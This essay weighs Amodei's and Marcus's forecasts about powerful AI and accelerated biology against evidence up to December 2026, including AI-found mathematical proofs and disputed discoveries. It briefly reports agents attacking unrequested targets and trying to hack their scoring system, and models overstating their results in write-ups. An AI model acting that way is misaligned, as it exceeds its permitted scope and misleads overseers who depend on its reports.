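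Marcus's critics have shown that it is unreliable to treat one model's failures as a sign that the whole approach is failing. He has done this repeatedly, and a later model, or one already on sale, has then succeeded. His claim that the limits of early 2025 would not "magically change next year" relies on the same inference. The critics have not shown that the general weaknesses are gone, and neither side said in advance what score on new questions would settle the matter.

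Marcus made a testable prediction in his reply to Newton. He would "bet a lot" that the returns on LLMs were diminishing "now or very soon", and he had often speculated that progress might slow for five years. But he would not bet the human species on it, and he thought that even a 5% chance of his being wrong was reason enough to prepare immediately. Greenblatt says much the same about his own 6% estimate. The dispute over the date therefore matters less to whether governments should prepare than its tone suggests.

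### Would biology speed up that much?

Marcus did not address the essay's claims about biology, but others have tested them. Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, responded to the essay in *Levers for Biological Progress* in November 2024. He shares Amodei's hopes but thinks many of the bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational".

His simplest example is whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein if you give it a certain plant gene. Nobody really knows without trying it, even though the question sounds easy. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes still have unknown functions. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal, a result that even a brilliant theorist could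 not have deduced from the available data.

Biology experiments take time. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on thinking and analysis and four on waiting for cells to grow. If AI did all the thinking and analysis instantly, the project would still take four weeks, making it two and a half times as fast. AI could make a single project ten times as fast only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original time.

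Amodei's answer is to run many projects at once and have AI find ways to shorten the waiting. McCarty agrees that the waiting can be shortened. Laboratories could switch from *E. coli*, which doubles about every 20 minutes, to a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. But running more projects costs money. DNA made to order costs about $0.10 per letter, and the price has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, or about $300 of DNA, so testing a million such designs would cost about $300 million for the DNA alone.

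McCarty also doubts that a superintelligence could reach its full potential in biology today, because there is too little good data to train it. This objection is stronger against a program that predicts what cells do than against Amodei's virtual biologist, which would collect the data itself. But the virtual biologist would have to deal with the practical problems of laboratory work. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of the research organization FutureHouse, whose team spent six months tracing an experiment's repeated failures to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. Rodriques expects people to remain heavily involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

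Another doubt is how much extra intelligence would help. The economics blog Noahpinion discusses a conjecture that becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder: past a certain point, any improvement is marginal. If that is true, an AI much smarter than a Nobel winner might not achieve much more than one. The conjecture is a weaker objection to a country of geniuses, which would also have the advantages of speed and numbers.

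Even good discoveries can fail to reach people. McCarty describes a rice that survives two weeks of flooding. Many farmers in South Asia could not get it at first because others refused to trade with members of certain castes. Amodei had already argued in his essay that medicine is unusual because people generally do use new drugs once they exist. That seems right for rich countries, but he is less confident about poor ones.

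McCarty does not discuss clinical trials, where the timeline is tightest. Amodei allows about a year per drug from start to finish and "a few tries". At that rate, five successive tries, each building on the last, would take five years, which is the whole of his shorter period. They would take ten years at two years each, and thirty at six years each. Three successive tries would fit into ten years only if each took no more than three years and four months, and into five years only if each took 20 months or less. Testing more drugs at the same time would not shorten this sequence.

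Discoveries that come late in the period also have less time to reach patients. If discoveries arrive evenly over five years and each needs one year of trials, four-fifths of the resulting treatments will be ready by the end. If each needs three years, only two-fifths will be. Slow trials therefore threaten Amodei's predictions about health more than his prediction about science, because biologists could make a century's worth of discoveries in a few years while patients waited much longer for the treatments.

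Aging is the hardest case. A trial might give a drug to 1,000 people aged 80 and compare them with 1,000 others who do not take it. If 5% of the untreated group die each year and the drug halves that rate, about 50 untreated people and 25 treated people will die in the first year, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Researchers could therefore learn quickly that a powerful drug saves lives, but they could not learn that it lets people live to 150 until one of those 80-year-olds did so 70 years later, and five such trials in succession would take 350 years.

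Biomarkers could give an earlier answer, but researchers would first have to show that a change in the biomarker leads to a longer life, and in humans that also means waiting. In October 2024, Stuart Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, told Gizmodo that he wished people would stop promising lives of 100, 120 or 150 years. He was not talking about Amodei, but the objection applies to Amodei too, because even if the drug existed in 2036, nobody could show that it worked that well.

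## How the forecasts stood in December 2026

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was 2026. In the first week of December, no AI system known to the public met his full definition, although AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Those results also test Marcus's doubt that AI would soon do Nobel-level work on its own.

### Powerful AI, property by property

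Under Amodei's definition, the AI must be smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields, and one of his examples is proving unsolved theorems. AI can now do this. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. As Quanta reported, 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) showed that it need not by finding one that "blows up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point.

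The search took about 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI's staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some aimed at a proof that flows stay smooth and others at a counterexample. Agents in the same group could communicate. The successful group did up to 880,000 hours of work, equivalent to about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

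In the Navier–Stokes work, AI also worked for days at a time and cooperated in large numbers, as the definition requires. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes a longer project, in which dozens of agents under one researcher spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s.

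The evidence from everyday research is weaker. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At that rate, a project that required three such tasks in a row would succeed only about 10% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent. The agents' performance was also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

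Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of originality.

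AI can solve a Millennium problem and still do badly at inventing training methods, partly because proofs are easy to check. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, at least one will almost certainly find it, and the proof checker Lean will reject the failed attempts. An AI that invents a training method has to spend compute on an experiment to test each idea, and then interpret the result correctly.

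There is less evidence for the other properties. Amodei's definition calls for millions of copies, and ten thousand agents are 1% of one million, though OpenAI may have had spare computers. The autumn's mathematical results came from computers alone, so they do not show that AI can run laboratory equipment or use a screen and mouse better than the most capable people.

Amodei also expects powerful AI to ask for clarification when necessary, but he has described agents that acted very differently. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarizes his account of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system scoring them.

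### Amodei's newer dates

Amodei does not say that powerful AI has arrived. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away or considerably further off. He saw "a decent chance" of it in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. Fortune (2026) reported this more definitely, as a statement that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and suggested it might be his most explicit prediction yet.

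Amodei's main argument was that AI has improved predictably for a decade as companies have trained it with more computing power. If that continues, he wrote, AI will surpass people at nearly every task within a few years at most. He added that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on later models. The trend is real, but a steady rise in measured ability doesn't show how much ability a two-week research project needs. In a footnote, Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do, with 50% reliability, tasks that take people about four hours, which is still far short of two weeks.

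In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the same trends continued for "only a year or two longer". In September he argued for slowing down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him on the value of gaining a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", which implies that models had not yet reached those levels.

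In October 2024, January 2026 and June 2026, Amodei put the earliest arrival of powerful AI one to two years ahead. This somewhat supports Marcus's complaint that AGI is always two or three years away. But the dates are compatible, since powerful AI in the second half of 2027 would fit the range Amodei gave Lex Fridman in 2024 and both later ranges.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" is less likely to come true, because only a few months remain. Its co-founder Jack Clark, who had given the same dates, has since made a more cautious prediction. In May 2026 he told Axios it was "more likely than not" that by the end of 2028 people could ask an AI to build a better version of itself and it would do so entirely on its own. If powerful AI must be able to do virtually all AI research, as Greenblatt assumed, Clark's new prediction allows almost two years more than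 his old one.

### Has AI done Nobel-level work?

Solving a Millennium problem is work of Nobel caliber, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Marcus doubted that AI would "conceive of and execute" such work on its own within a few years. 18 months later, AI agents had executed it. He also said AI lacked logic, but a proof that passes every check in Lean is logically sound by the strictest standard available.

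It is harder to say whether the agents also conceived the work. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the two were building on a research program begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

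Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies this. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) adds that Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that nothing he typed into it in the preceding two months could have influenced its model. The agents deserve more of the credit if OpenAI is right than if Buckmaster is, because in his account people supplied an important idea and the agents carried it out. People chose the problem in either case, but a human mathematician would not lose credit for solving a problem that someone else chose.

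There is also a dispute about which problem OpenAI solved. Its proof concerns a fluid subject to a smooth outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, a stronger result. The mathematician Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI, so their proof fits Marcus's expectation that AI would give human scientists "plenty of leverage".

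Mathematicians have so far learned little from OpenAI's proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several mathematicians accept that the 166-page manuscript is correct but find it very hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". That difficulty limits the proof's value to other mathematicians, but it is no reason to deny that AI solved the problem.

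Biology has produced nothing comparable. The closest case came in September 2026, when Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Nobody yet knew in early October what the system does, according to CNN (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

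Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). That response addresses copying better than it addresses human guidance. To settle how much the agents did by themselves, Anthropic would have to publish the instructions people gave them and the choices people made during the search.

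Even if the agents worked entirely alone, they were analyzing existing data, and Amodei says people wrongly expect AI to be limited to that role. His virtual biologist would also run laboratory experiments to find out what the enzymes do. The original CRISPR was already past this stage for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. Marcus's doubt has therefore proved wrong about carrying out mathematical work, but it still stands for laboratory science, where the "few years" he allowed are not yet over.

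### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also staked money on a more precise prediction. On December 30, 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, the bet has a positive expected value for Brundage only if he is at least 91% likely to win. The tasks are:

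1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
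7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. They can take months to deliberate if they need to. A single system need not do every task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

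In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would do more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025.

The strongest evidence for Brundage concerns the proofs. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing machine-checkable proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, yet OpenAI published one together with its ordinary proof. AI has also translated other people's proofs into this form, which is harder than translating one's own. Besides the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it has translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is about 15,000 pages long. The company Axiom Math (October 2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*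 that dozens of agents directed by its staff did this in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Marcus and Brundage later made the bet's test easier by limiting it to papers that rely on theorems already in computer-checked libraries, or close to them. But the test is harder in that the AI must translate all 20 papers correctly, and they are chosen from different areas of mathematics. A system that translates 95% of papers correctly would pass only 36% of the time, and one that translates 99% correctly would pass 82% of the time. Famous successes don't show how often AI fails, but with a year left, AI looks likely to succeed at this task.

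The evidence on code is less clear. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its coding program, Claude Code. But Anthropic's programmers are experts who can catch mistakes, and the task requires bug-free code for a user who can't catch them. OpenAI reported a 25% success rate for one kind of coding, which suggests that reliability was still a problem in October.

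On the discovery task, the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result can count as a scientific discovery, whether people were too involved, and whether a proof that taught mathematicians so little can be paradigm-shifting. Their ruling may decide the bet, because Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. If AI fails at both the Pulitzer-caliber books and the Oscar-caliber screenplays, it must do everything else on the list, including the discovery.

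### How Marcus explains the progress

Marcus accepts that AI has made real progress, but he credits it to the neurosymbolic approach he has long recommended. His *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) identifies Claude Code as that advance. At the center of its leaked source code, he found a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, written in the IF-THEN style of classical AI, and he concluded that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". In a post on X the following month, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and called Claude Code's success "complete vindication", but added that it was "still not AGI".

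Marcus is right that Claude Code combines an LLM with ordinary software, and this supports his old claim that LLMs would need such help. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each part. Measuring that would require running an old model with the new software and a new model with the old software. His definition of neurosymbolic AI is also so broad that nearly any useful LLM product would qualify. Even if he was right about how AI would improve, he could still be wrong about how soon.

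In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI helps build better AI. The post warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company wanted AI laboratories, including its own, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown.

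In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus called the post "to some degree" a "bait and switch", because Anthropic had raised the prospect of losing control but had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control". This is a fair criticism of the evidence, since the post's best-known figure, an eightfold rise in code output per person, need not mean eight times as much progress. But Anthropic presented the full version as a possibility, and Epoch's test and OpenAI's 46% measure progress towards it better than the volume of code does.

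Marcus has been more generous about mathematics. When OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved an almost 80-year-old belief about distances between points on a plane, Marcus (2026) called the result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. OpenAI released many more results in October. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. He said it was impossible to tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed the system's design, its training or how often it failed.

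Those are the right questions about whether success in mathematics will carry over to biology. They also mark a change in Marcus's tone. He dismissed Amodei's forecast as absurd in about March 2025, but by October 2026 he was saying that the evidence did not settle whether AI had taken a real step towards AGI.

In the weeks that followed, Marcus (2026) wrote mostly about financial markets, and said on November 5 that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". A fall in share prices is poor evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, though it might mean that investors had paid too much for AI companies.

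### Why nobody can score the biology forecast yet

Amodei's compressed century begins only when powerful AI exists. If that happened at the end of 2027, his 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2037. He made no forecast for weaker AI, so the pace of progress in biology before powerful AI exists would neither confirm nor refute his prediction. In January 2026 he still thought "a century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade" was likely.

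Amodei's claim that major discoveries would become at least ten times as frequent could be tested sooner. He guesses that about one is made each year now. If they arrive at random at that average rate, five or more would occur in one year by chance only about once in 270 years, so a couple of years with ten each would be strong evidence that something had changed. However, major discoveries are hard to recognize when they are made. A panel of biologists could agree on criteria now, before anyone knows which discoveries AI will make, but such a panel might have overlooked CRISPR in the 1980s.
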